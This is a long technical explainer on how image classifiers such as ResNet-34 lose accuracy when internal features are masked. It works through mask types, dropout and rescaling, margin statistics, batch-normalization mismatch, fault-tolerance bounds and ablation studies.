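# How image classifiers lose accuracy when their internal features are masked

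## Masked features and the accuracy curve

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives one score per class. The outputs of the earlier layers are the network's features, or activations. Masking a feature means replacing it with a value that does not depend on the image, usually zero, and then running the rest of the network. Accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label, usually drops as a result, sometimes by almost nothing and sometimes to the level of guessing. An accuracy curve plots accuracy against the share of masked features.

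An image classifier can lose some of its internal features by accident when a phone and a server each run part of the network over a bad connection. Researchers also remove features on purpose to find out which parts of a network matter. In both cases, researchers plot accuracy against the fraction of features missing.

### From image to label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets, a family of networks still used in masking experiments. The 34-layer version, ResNet-34, takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of 7 × 7 × 3 weights learned in training. Each filter slides across the image, and at each stop the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to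 convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, or channel. The filters move two pixels at a time, and the image has a border of three zeros on each side, so each filter makes $\lfloor (224 + 6 - 7)/2 \rfloor + 1 = 112$ stops in each direction. The layer's output is therefore a tensor (a multidimensional array) of 112 × 112 × 64 activations.

Filters deeper in the network span all the channels in the layer below. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and its output at each position is a sum of 64 terms, one per incoming channel. Zeroing one incoming channel removes one term from every such sum in the next layer and leaves the other 63 unchanged.

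Two simpler operations follow each convolution. The first is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed as a way to speed up training. It centres and scales each activation $x$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training, with one pair per feature map. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current small batch of images. At test time the layer uses stored values that describe the training data, so masking features does not change them. The second operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(x, 0)$, so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same. Because zero is an ordinary activation after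 a ReLU, it is a less unusual replacement value there than elsewhere.

A residual connection adds a block's input $x$, channel by channel, to the output of the block's layers, $F(x)$, so that the block computes $F(x) + x$. Kaiming He and colleagues added these connections because very deep networks without them trained badly. Masking a channel of $F(x)$ before the addition leaves the same channel of $x$ in place, while masking the channel after the addition removes both, so a description of a masking experiment has to include where the mask is applied.

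Deeper layers of ResNet-34 produce smaller grids with more channels, going from 56 × 56 × 64 to 28 × 28 × 128, then 14 × 14 × 256 and finally 7 × 7 × 512. The network then averages each of the 512 final maps to a single number. A last linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns those 512 numbers into 1,000 class scores. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network chooses the class with the highest probability as the label.

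### What a mask removes

Write $z$ for the activations of one layer and $m$ for an array of zeros and ones. Masking with zeros is then

$$z' = m * z$$

where $*$ multiplies element by element. The masked fraction $p$ is the share of zeros in $m$, and the kept share is $q = 1 - p$. For a fill value $c$ other than zero, the formula becomes $z' = m * z + (1 - m) * c$. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, model lost network packets with the zero-fill product, and *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) applies it to the units of a layer to find the ones a task depends on. Papers disagree about the letters, though. In the best-known paper on random masking $p$ stands for the kept share, so "p = 0.8" can mean that 80% of the features are gone or that 80% are still there.

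Very different masks can remove the same fraction of activations. For example, a 2 × 2 × 3 tensor can have two channels, A and B, each a grid of two rows and three columns, for twelve activations in all. Each mask below removes six of them, so $p = 1/2$. A slash separates the two rows of a grid.

| What the mask removes | Channel A | Channel B | Means of A and B | Means after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
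| Nothing | 4 5 2 / 4 3 0 | 0 1 3 / 0 2 6 | 3 and 2 | – |
| Six single elements | 4 0 2 / 0 0 0 | 0 1 3 / 0 2 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| The whole of channel B | 4 5 2 / 4 3 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Three positions, in both channels | 0 5 0 / 4 3 0 | 0 1 0 / 0 2 0 | 2 and 0.5 | 4 and 1 |

The element mask thins out both channels. The channel mask leaves A untouched and wipes out whatever pattern B's filter responds to, everywhere in the image. The spatial mask keeps both kinds of feature but blanks out parts of the scene. (All three change only four numbers, because two of the six masked activations were zero to begin with. The masked fraction counts features, and it is a poor measure of how much information has gone.)

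The contrast between masking single elements and masking whole channels is much sharper in a real layer than in the toy one. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that if a mask drops each element independently with probability $p$, it removes an entire map of $j$ elements with probability $p^j$. For a 28 × 28 map, that is about $10^{-236}$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $10^{-36}$ at $p = 0.9$. Neighbouring activations in a map also tend to be similar, because neighbouring patches of a photograph are similar, so the remaining activations retain much of the information in the dropped ones. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) describe this problem in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, where they trained a network to locate human joints. Dropping single activations at random lengthened training and did not stop the network from overfitting,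 or fitting quirks of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Performance improved when they switched to dropping whole feature maps, with one random draw per map.

The evidence does not establish that a channel mask always lowers accuracy more than an element mask at equal $p$. Tompson and colleagues studied masking as a training aid. In a test on a finished network, Ulhaq (2020), in *Mobile-Cloud Inference for Collaborative Intelligence*, removed either random elements or entire channels from a 28 × 28 × 128 layer of ResNet-34 and found roughly the same accuracy both ways.

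Spatial masks are mostly used in training. *Image-Feature Weak-to-Strong Consistency* (2024) describes one that blanks the same random rectangle in every channel. The rectangle is half as high and half as wide as the feature map, so the mask removes a quarter of the positions.

### Where features go missing

In split inference, a phone or other small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. According to Ulhaq, this reduces computation on the phone, may reduce the amount of data sent, and keeps the original image on the device. At the 28 × 28 × 128 layer of ResNet-34, the phone would send 100,352 activations per image, compared with 150,528 numbers in the image itself, before any compression. If packets are lost, some activations never reach the server. The missing activations differ from image to image, so the experiment that simulates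 this loss draws a new mask for every pass through the network.

By contrast, a faulty memory cell or arithmetic unit can hold the same part of a layer at a constant value for every image, which amounts to a fixed mask. Channel pruning, in which engineers permanently delete feature maps to make a network smaller and faster, also amounts to a fixed mask. A fixed mask may happen to affect features that matter more or less than average, which shifts the measured accuracy across the whole test set, whereas with fresh masks these differences average out over thousands of images.

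When features are masked independently, the fraction masked by a fresh mask also matches the target only on average. With 128 channels and $p = 0.5$, that fraction has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points; with 100,352 single elements, the standard deviation is under 0.2 points. Experimenters can avoid this variation by masking an exact number of units.

The fourth source of missing features is deliberate masking in experiments, usually called ablation, which measures a unit's contribution by how much worse the network does without it. A unit here is a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for working out what networks compute, lists zero and the unit's average activation as the usual fill values.

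Ablation experiments often use targeted masks, which remove units in order of some score, either most or least important first. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks neurons by ablating each one alone and measuring accuracy on a separate test set. This kind of ranking misses redundancy. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy, so both rank as unimportant and a mask that removes only "unimportant" channels will remove both. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou that accounts for such interactions by estimating each neuron's Shapley value, which is roughly its average contribution across many different sets of other neurons. Random masks need no ranking, and they simulate packet loss better because a bad radio link drops channels regardless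 of their importance.

Accuracy at a given masking percentage also depends on which layers are masked and how many. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, masked every hidden layer of a small fully connected network, but only the last three layers of their convolutional networks. Damage compounds across layers. If independent masks remove 30% of the units in each of three successive layers, only about $0.7^3$, or 34%, of the routes that pass through one unit per layer survive intact.

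Masking features differs from masking pixels and from removing weights. Blanking out part of a photograph changes the input, so the network computes all its features from the altered picture, including new ones for the edges of the blank patch. Removing weights changes the network itself and is equivalent to masking features only in special cases. Deleting all of a unit's outgoing weights has exactly the same effect as masking it with zero, but deleting its incoming weights may not. If batch normalization follows the convolution, it turns an input of zero into $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. When that number is positive, the ReLU passes it on, so the "removed" channel sends a constant to the next layer on every image. Morcos and colleagues stress that they ablated only activations, not weights. Because of this difference, evidence from weight pruning may not carry over directly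 to masked features.

### Dropout and rescaling

Random masks are most commonly used in training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which omits a random half of the units for each training image. The aim was to prevent overfitting, and in particular co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method in full in *Dropout*. The mask changes each time a training image is used, so a network with $n$ units trains as a collection of $2^n$ thinned networks that share their weights. They often found it best to drop 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units, which lie between input and output. At test time, the network uses all its units.

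After that switch, a unit in the next layer that trained on half its inputs receives all of them, so its sum roughly doubles. Srivastava and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the trained weights by the kept share, $q$, at test time. They noted that multiplying the surviving activations by $1/q$ during training is equivalent and requires no change to the test network.

An experimenter can apply the same factor when masking a finished network that was trained without dropout. At $q = 1/2$ it doubles every surviving activation, as in the last column of the table above. Averaged over all possible random masks, the rescaled activation equals the original, but the result for any single mask can be far from it. For example, the channel mask in the table turns means of 3 and 2 into 6 and 0. The spread grows quickly with the masked fraction $p$, because the standard deviation of a rescaled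 activation is $\sqrt{p/q}$ times its original value. That multiple is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 3 at $p = 0.9$. Not every experiment rescales (Okada and Nishio's packet-loss equation has no such factor), and two curves from one network can differ only because one was rescaled and the other was not.

### Drawing and summarising the curve

To draw an accuracy curve for a fixed random mask, an experimenter puts the units of the chosen layer in random order, masks the first few, runs the whole test set and records the accuracy. The experimenter then masks a few more units and tests again, continuing until every unit is masked. A single order is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the procedure with other random orders and averages the results. Morcos and colleagues used 10 random orders and plotted the standard deviation across them.

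The left end of the curve is the accuracy of the intact network. The right end is chance level, because once every feature in a layer is a constant, and no shortcut carries information around that layer, the output no longer depends on the image and every image gets the same label. On a test set with equal numbers of images per class, that label is correct for $1/K$ of the images, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy often falls to chance level well before $p = 1$.

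Many papers report top-5 accuracy for ImageNet, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. Ordinary accuracy is then called top-1. One of Ioffe and Szegedy's networks, given a single crop of each image, scored 74.8% top-1 and 92.2% top-5. Masking that moves the true class from first place to third lowers top-1 accuracy but not top-5, so a top-5 curve tends to look more robust than a top-1 curve from the same network. Chance accuracy is also higher for top-5, at 0.5%. Morcos and colleagues used top-5 for their ImageNet network, so their curve for it is not directly comparable with top-1 results from other papers.

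Comparing many networks calls for a single number per curve. One choice is the area under the curve, which is simply accuracy averaged over all masked fractions from 0 to 1. Morcos and colleagues computed a normalised version of it for 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Another is the largest masked fraction at which the network keeps 90% of its original accuracy, here $p_{90}$ for short. For a network that starts at 90%, the cut-off is 81%. (A drop of ten percentage points would put it at 80%, and 90% of the margin above a 10% chance level at 82%, so the definition needs stating.)

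Two networks can have the same area under the accuracy curve but very different values of $p_{90}$. For example, suppose two ten-class networks both start at 90% accuracy and end at 10%. The first loses accuracy in a straight line, while the second loses none until half its features are masked and then drops immediately to chance. Both have an area of 0.5, but $p_{90}$ is about 11% for the first and 50% for the second. An engineer deciding how much packet loss a system can tolerate needs $p_{90}$, although it doesn't measure what happens beyond the cut-off.

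Either number also depends on whether anything was retrained after the masking. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, fell only from 88.23% to 87.50% accuracy on the 100-class set CIFAR-100 after losing 90% of its channels. The experimenters used a selection method to choose which channels to keep, and for each selection they trained a new linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the surviving features. The result shows that a tenth of the channels holds most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, although by the $p_{90}$ measure it looks like near-immunity to masking. An accuracy curve in the sense used here keeps the later layers exactly as training left them, with weights fitted with all the channels present.

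## Why accuracy falls: what masking does to the signal

Masking a feature removes a term from the sums that later layers compute. If the removed terms favoured the right class, the network can choose another class instead. Masking also changes the typical size of those sums, so a network with biases or batch normalization can mislabel an image even when the remaining terms favour the right class. The last linear layer is the best place to study the loss of terms on its own, because after it the network only compares scores.

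### The margin of a single image

Take one image, its right class and one rival class. In ResNet-34 each class score is a weighted sum of the 512 final features, plus a bias that can wait until later. The margin, meaning the right class's score minus the rival's, is therefore also a sum with one term per feature:

$$M=\sum_i c_i,\qquad c_i=(w_i^{\text{right}}-w_i^{\text{rival}})\,z_i$$

The network ranks the right class above the rival when $M>0$. Some of the contributions $c_i$ are usually negative, even for images that the network labels correctly.

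Now mask each feature independently with probability $p$. Feature $i$ contributes $c_i$ with probability $q = 1-p$ and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has mean $qc_i$ and variance $q(1-q)c_i^2$. Means add up, and so do the variances of independent terms:

$$\text{mean}=q\sum_i c_i,\qquad \text{variance}=q(1-q)\sum_i c_i^2$$

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the margin in standard deviations:

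$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The square root depends only on the masked fraction. The ratio $R$ depends on the image, the rival and the trained weights, and it measures how much the contributions agree. With $n$ features, $R$ is at most $\sqrt{n}$, which it reaches when all the contributions are equal. If a single feature supplies the whole margin, $R$ is 1.

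A sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no small group of terms dominates it, so the number of standard deviations can be converted directly into an error rate. In *Fast dropout training*, Wang and Manning (2013) used this approximation to replace dropout's random masks with a calculation, which made training about ten times faster. *A Deterministic Approximation to Neural SDEs* (2020) puts the practical minimum layer width for the approximation at about 20 units.

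Suppose 60 features each contribute +1 to the margin and 40 each contribute −1. The intact margin is 20, the squared contributions add up to 100, and $R = 20/10 = 2$. The table gives the resulting error rates. Its last column is for a network with four copies of every feature.

| Masked fraction | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Mean in standard deviations | Error | Error with four copies, masked independently |
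|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 25% | 9% |

At $p = 0.9$ about ten features survive, on average six for the right class and four against it, and it does not take much bad luck to reverse that majority. (An exact count gives an error of 25.5% if a coin toss settles the ties, which occur for about 11% of masks.)

When the correct class is compared with one wrong class, the error rate approaches 50% as the last features are masked. With more classes the error rate can go higher, because the correct class has to outscore all the others. If each of the nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem outscores the correct one 2.3% of the time, the total error rate is at most the sum, about 21%. It is normally lower, because the same mask affects all nine comparisons and their errors tend to occur together.

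An accuracy curve averages these error rates over a test set in which every image has its own $R$. To keep a lead of two standard deviations over the nearest rival class, an image needs $R = 2$ at a masked fraction of 0.5 and $R = 6$ at 0.9. As the masked fraction grows, a network therefore misclassifies the images with the most conflicting evidence first, and it can still classify the rest reliably.

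The calculations above treat an image's feature values as fixed, but the values also vary if masks in earlier layers have disturbed them. Bayer, Osendorfer and colleagues (2013) included this variation in *On Fast Dropout and its Applicability to Recurrent Networks*. In their calculation, a feature with mean $\mu_i$, variance $\sigma_i^2$ and weight $w_i$ adds $w_i^2\,[q(1-q)\mu_i^2+q\sigma_i^2]$ to the variance of the sum. This requires assuming that the features vary independently. Features disturbed by the same earlier mask do not vary independently, so the calculation is most reliable when only one layer is masked.

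### Why copies help, and when they do not

With four copies of every feature, 240 features contribute +1 and 160 contribute −1. The sum of the contributions is four times as large, but the square root of the sum of squares only doubles, from 10 to 20, so $R$ rises from 2 to 4. In general, $r$ copies multiply $R$ by $\sqrt{r}$, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds $q/p$ by $r$. The fourfold network at $p = 0.9$ therefore makes as many errors as the original at $p = 0.69$. The larger margin does not cause this improvement, since dividing all the weights by four would restore the original margin and leave $R$ at 4.

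The benefit depends on masking the copies separately. If one random draw masks all four copies of a feature together, the layer behaves like 100 blocks that contribute +4 or −4 each. The contributions still sum to 80, but the square root of the sum of squares is 40, so $R$ falls back to 2. The error at $p = 0.9$ is then 25%, the same as without the copies.

Neighbouring activations in a feature map partly duplicate each other, so by this arithmetic a channel mask should do more harm than an element mask. Accuracy was roughly equal under the two masks in Ulhaq's test, which suggests that much of the useful duplication in that ResNet-34 layer lies across channels. This is an inference from one layer of one network, and measurements of redundancy provide more direct evidence.

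### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Multiplying the surviving features by $1/q$ returns the mean margin to its intact value, but in a readout without biases it doesn't change any predicted label. Every class score grows by the same factor, so at $q = 0.1$ scores of 9 and 7 become 90 and 70, and the same class wins under any given mask. The margin's standard deviation also grows by this factor. The softmax probabilities do change, because larger gaps between scores give more confident predictions.

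A ReLU alone does not change this conclusion. For any positive number $a$, $\max(ax,0)=a\max(x,0)$, so scaling the input to a stack of convolutions and ReLUs without biases by $a$ also scales the scores by $a$. Rescaling matters when the network adds or subtracts a term that the mask did not rescale: a bias, the input carried around a block by a residual connection, or the stored mean that batch normalization subtracts.

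If the biases in the example with $R = 2$ favour the rival by 3, the intact margin is $20 - 3 = 17$. At $p = 0.9$ the features contribute 2 on average, while the biases still contribute −3. The mean margin is therefore −1 with a standard deviation of 3, and the network errs 63% of the time. Rescaling brings the mean margin back to 17 with a standard deviation of 30, which lowers the error rate to 29%.

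Inside the network, this kind of imbalance makes some ReLU units switch on or off when they shouldn't. A unit whose inputs add up to 10 and whose bias is −4 outputs 6. If the mask shrinks the sum to 3, the unit outputs 0. With the signs reversed, a unit whose inputs add up to −10 and whose bias is 4 should output 0, but if the mask shrinks the sum to −3, it outputs $-3 + 4 = 1$.

Rescaling also fails to restore the average output of a ReLU. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −3, so the intact unit outputs zero. At $q = 0.5$, with doubling, the four equally likely masks give sums of 0, 6, −6 and 0. These sums still average to zero, but the ReLU turns the −6 into 0, so masking biases the average output upward, from 0 to 1.5.

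In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) derived the same dependence for networks with zeros filling gaps in their inputs rather than in their internal features. They proved that the output of a linear network without biases, averaged over random weights and inputs, is proportional to the kept share. With biases, each layer multiplies and then adds, so the average output still depends on the kept share but is no longer proportional to it. Dividing the inputs by the kept share removes the dependence in both cases. For ReLUs, they could prove only a lower bound on the output, and only for positive average weights, for the reason shown in the +3 and −3 example.

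In their medical example, a network trained on hospital records predicted a higher risk of death for one patient as the number of examinations on file rose, whatever their results. Dividing by the kept share during both training and use largely removed this trend. It also raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, by 0.005 to 0.016 on five disease-prediction tasks. Those networks were trained with the correction, so the gains don't carry over to a classifier that is rescaled only after training.

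McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, simulated faulty chips that drop random blocks of four elements from a language model's matrix products. In models trained without faults, this flattened the predicted probabilities and also changed the scores relative to one another. Multiplying all the scores by one number could undo the flattening but not the relative changes. If a classifier is judged on its top label, only the relative changes can reduce its accuracy, because flattening alone leaves the same label on top.

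### Stored statistics that no longer fit

Batch normalization is where the size of the sums matters most in many convolutional networks. The convolution before it often has no bias, because the shift $\beta$ does the same job. Call its output $s=\sum_i w_i z_i$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. These are the values that the layer stores. Masking the inputs at random, without rescaling, lowers the average of $s$ to $q\mu$, and the layer goes on subtracting $\mu$. The normalized value, which should average zero, now averages

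$$\frac{q\mu-\mu}{\sigma}=-(1-q)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

before the layer applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With half the inputs masked, a channel with $\mu = 2\sigma$ shifts down by one standard deviation and a channel with $\mu = -2\sigma$ shifts up by one. Inputs that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of $\mu$ depends on the balance of positive and negative weights, and a layer can contain both kinds of channel.

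The next ReLU makes the effects of the two shifts very unequal. If the normalized values are roughly normal, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the average output after the ReLU is 0.40 in the intact network. In channels shifted by −1, the average falls to 0.08, and in channels shifted by +1, it rises to 1.08, nearly three times its usual value.

These outputs are the inputs of the next convolution, which has its own stored mean. We can follow the effect through later layers with a toy network in which all channels have the same ratio $\mu/\sigma$, each sum is proportional to the average of its inputs, and the spread of the normalized values stays at 1. The mask covers half the inputs of the first layer in the table and none in later layers.

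| Ratio $\mu/\sigma$ in every layer | Average output of the first layer, as a share of normal | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 83% | 90% |

With the larger ratio, masking one layer brings the activations in all later layers close to zero, while with the smaller ratio the effect fades over later layers. These toy figures are not predictions for real networks, which mix ratios and signs and have residual connections that carry undisturbed values around each block. They do show how damage from one mask can either fade or grow with depth.

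Rescaling by $1/q$ brings the average of $s$ back to $\mu$ and removes the shift in the first normalization layer. It does not bring the variance back. Across images and fresh masks, the variance of the rescaled sum is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2\,E[z_i^2]$$

where $E[z_i^2]$ is the average square of feature $i$. The added term is noise from the mask, and the stored $\sigma^2$ doesn't include it.

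Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, studied the reverse case. They trained networks with dropout, so the stored variance included the mask noise, and then tested them without masks. The gap they measured between stored and real variance grew with depth in the network. In their formula, the size of the mismatch depends on $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is $R^2$ with weights in place of contributions. On CIFAR-10 this quantity averaged 2.9 in PreResNet, a narrow residual network, and 52.7 in the much wider Wide ResNet.

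The formula can be reversed to estimate how masking changes the variance in a network trained without dropout. Masking multiplies the variance by about 2.2 in PreResNet and about 1.2 in Wide ResNet, assuming $q = 0.5$ with rescaling, inputs distributed like a standard normal variable after a ReLU, and a correlation of 0.1 between features. Width protects both the normalization statistics and the margin because when many terms point the same way, their sum grows faster than the noise.

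Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, found the opposite change, a loss of variance, when weights are deleted. Activations vary less with each layer, until the last layers give nearly the same output for every image. Even a 10% loss per layer leaves only about 7% of the variance after 25 layers ($0.9^{25}$). This is compatible with the dropout result. Pruning in one step removes a fixed set of terms without rescaling the rest, so it shrinks the sums and adds no noise from one pass to the next, whereas dropout enlarges the surviving terms and adds noise on every pass. A fixed feature mask without rescaling should also shrink the sums without adding noise.

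Saikumar and Varghese derived the shrinkage for inputs with zero mean, so their analysis omits the shift $-(1-q)\mu/\sigma$ that occurs when inputs come out of a ReLU. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) describes the consequence for pruned networks more generally: later normalization layers and nonlinearities receive signals outside the range that the intact network produced, which contributes to the collapse of the pruned network's predictions.

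Stored statistics cause part of the loss, and the clearest evidence is that replacing them can recover some accuracy without changing the trained weights. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (2016) reports large reductions in error from re-estimating the variances of a dropout-trained network with the masks switched off. *Slimmable Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks that can run with different numbers of channels and have separate normalization statistics for each width. Mismatched statistics destroy no information by themselves, so accuracy lost to them is in principle recoverable. Errors from a reversed margin in the last layer are different, because the surviving features favour the wrong class under the trained weights.

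### A guarantee for the worst case

The margin calculation gives the probability of an error. For a safety-critical system, an engineer may want to know how many units can fail with no possibility of harm. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved such a limit for a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and a crashed neuron outputs 0, just like a masked one. The network's output is a weighted sum of these values. For every permitted input, the intact output lies within $\epsilon'$ of the function that the network is supposed to compute, and the application tolerates an error of up to $\epsilon$. Any set of $N_{\text{fail}}$ neurons can then crash, on any input, provided that

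$$N_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon'}{w_{\max}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest absolute weight from a hidden neuron to the output.

The proof starts from the fact that a crashed neuron removes at most $w_{\max}\times 1$ from the sum, so $N_{\text{fail}}$ crashes move the output by at most $N_{\text{fail}}\,w_{\max}$. Adding the original error $\epsilon'$ gives a total of at most $\epsilon$.

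For example, if a network has 1,000 hidden neurons, a largest weight of 0.01, an original error of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.15, the guarantee covers $(0.15 - 0.05)/0.01 = 10$ crashes, or 1% of the layer. If a single neuron had a weight of 0.05, the guarantee would cover two.

No better formula is possible under the same assumptions. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui constructed a case in which the crashed neurons all have the largest weight, output nearly 1, and push the network's output in the direction where it was already most wrong. In that case, one crash beyond the limit makes the error exceed the tolerance.

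In a network with several layers, an error in one neuron can reach every neuron in the next layer, so each layer multiplies the bound by the product of the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function. For example, a network might have three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, with a maximum slope of 1/4 and largest weights of 0.5 between layers and 0.01 at the output. A crash in the last hidden layer can move the output by at most 0.01. For a crash in the first hidden layer, the bound is $0.01\times(100\times0.5\times\tfrac14)^2\approx1.56$. The target function only takes values between 0 and 1, so this bound is uninformative even for a single crash.

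### Bounds for random failures

Random masks rarely hit the worst possible set of neurons. In the network with 1,000 hidden neurons, suppose half the output weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and every neuron outputs 0.5 on some input. If each neuron crashes with probability 0.1, about 100 crash. The resulting change in the network's output is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $0.005\times\sqrt{1000\times0.1\times0.9}\approx0.047$. The spare tolerance of 0.10 is about two standard deviations, so roughly 96% of masks stay within it, even though about ten times as many neurons crash as the guarantee allows.

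*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) averages the error over all sets of crashed neurons instead of taking the worst case, so the mean absolute weight replaces the largest. If that mean is 0.002 in the example, the limit rises from 10 crashes to 50. The new limit applies only to the average error, and it is still cautious because the proof adds up absolute values, ignoring cancellation between positive and negative contributions.

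The size of the error also depends on the input. In small random networks with ReLUs, the worst crash on the worst input caused an error about a hundred times as large as the worst crash on an average input. Testing every combination of crashes was barely feasible even for a small network. For one with 48 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, testing all sets of up to five crashes on 60,000 images took about $10^{11}$ runs and two months.

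A later analysis treats each crash as an independent random event, as in the margin calculation. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, approximated the output error by adding up the effect of each neuron on its own. If losing neuron $i$ lowers the output by $c_i$, then for small $p$ the error has

$$\text{mean}\approx-p\sum_i c_i,\qquad\text{variance}\approx p\sum_i c_i^2$$

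These essentially match the formulas for the margin, since $p(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$ when few neurons fail. The analysis adds conditions under which the formulas hold through several nonlinear layers.

Their two extreme cases correspond to the largest possible $R$ and to $R = 1$. If the output is the average of $n$ interchangeable neurons, each with the value 1, its variance under random crashes is about $p/n$. If the output copies one neuron, the variance is about $p$ however many neurons the layer has. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, the standard deviation is 0.001 for the average and 0.032 for the copy.

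In experiments on digit recognition, the variance fell in proportion to $1/n$ as the layer became wider. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also trained networks of about 100 sigmoid neurons with dropout rates between 0 and 6%, and tested whether they could use theory to rank the networks by dropout rate. The variance formula put 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% to 32% for a bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices and so grows exponentially with depth.

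The analysis does not apply to most of an accuracy curve. It assumes failure rates of at most about one in a thousand, layers of at least 100 or so neurons, and a smooth network in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The approximation can fail for ReLUs, though El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that it correctly predicted the size of the error in VGG16, a convolutional network that uses them. At a masked fraction of 0.5, so many neurons are missing that the total effect in a deep network is no longer the sum of their separate effects.

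Guarantees of this kind are also stricter than preserving accuracy requires. They limit how far the output can move, but a label changes only when another class scores higher than the right one. If the right class leads by 20, every score can move by 9 without changing the label, because the lead shrinks by at most 18. The guarantees also assume the worst choice of neurons and the worst input, and make no allowance for cancellation. For these reasons, the number of failures a network is guaranteed to survive is far smaller than the number it survives in a typical test.

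Computing the exact average effect of random failures is impractical. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and 512 features allow $2^{512}$ masks. Sampling takes much less computation. A thousand random masks are enough to estimate an error rate of 25% on one image with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

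## Measured curves: which layers and which features matter

How fast a trained network loses accuracy depends on what it has learned, which layer is masked, and whether the mask is random or aimed at particular features. Masking a small random share of a late layer's features usually does little harm, but masking the same share of the first layer can ruin accuracy. Masking the few features that a class depends on can also ruin accuracy on that class. Most of the measurements date from 2017 to 2019 and come from older networks, such as AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012, and the early ResNets.

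### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network that has memorized its training images depends more on individual units than one that has learned general patterns. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They trained several versions of each, shuffling a different share of the training labels each time. A shuffled label is unrelated to its image, so a network can learn it only by memorizing that image.

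They then masked units in random order, in all hidden layers of the digit network and the last three layers of the other two. They measured accuracy (top-5 for ImageNet) on the training images, because no network can predict a shuffled label for an image it has never seen. All the networks started close to 100%, so the curves differ only in how fast they fall.

Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true ones, although the order of the curves did not always exactly match the share of shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues explain this by saying that memorizing thousands of unrelated facts uses more of the network's capacity than learning a few general rules, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be needed. If so, memorized images would have a lower $R$ in the margin calculation, because fewer features agree on the right label, but nobody in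 this work measured $R$ directly.

The effect is not limited to removing whole units. When Morcos and colleagues instead added random noise to every unit, scaled to how much that unit normally varies, the networks with shuffled labels were again the more fragile. (They ran this test on the digit and CIFAR-10 networks.)

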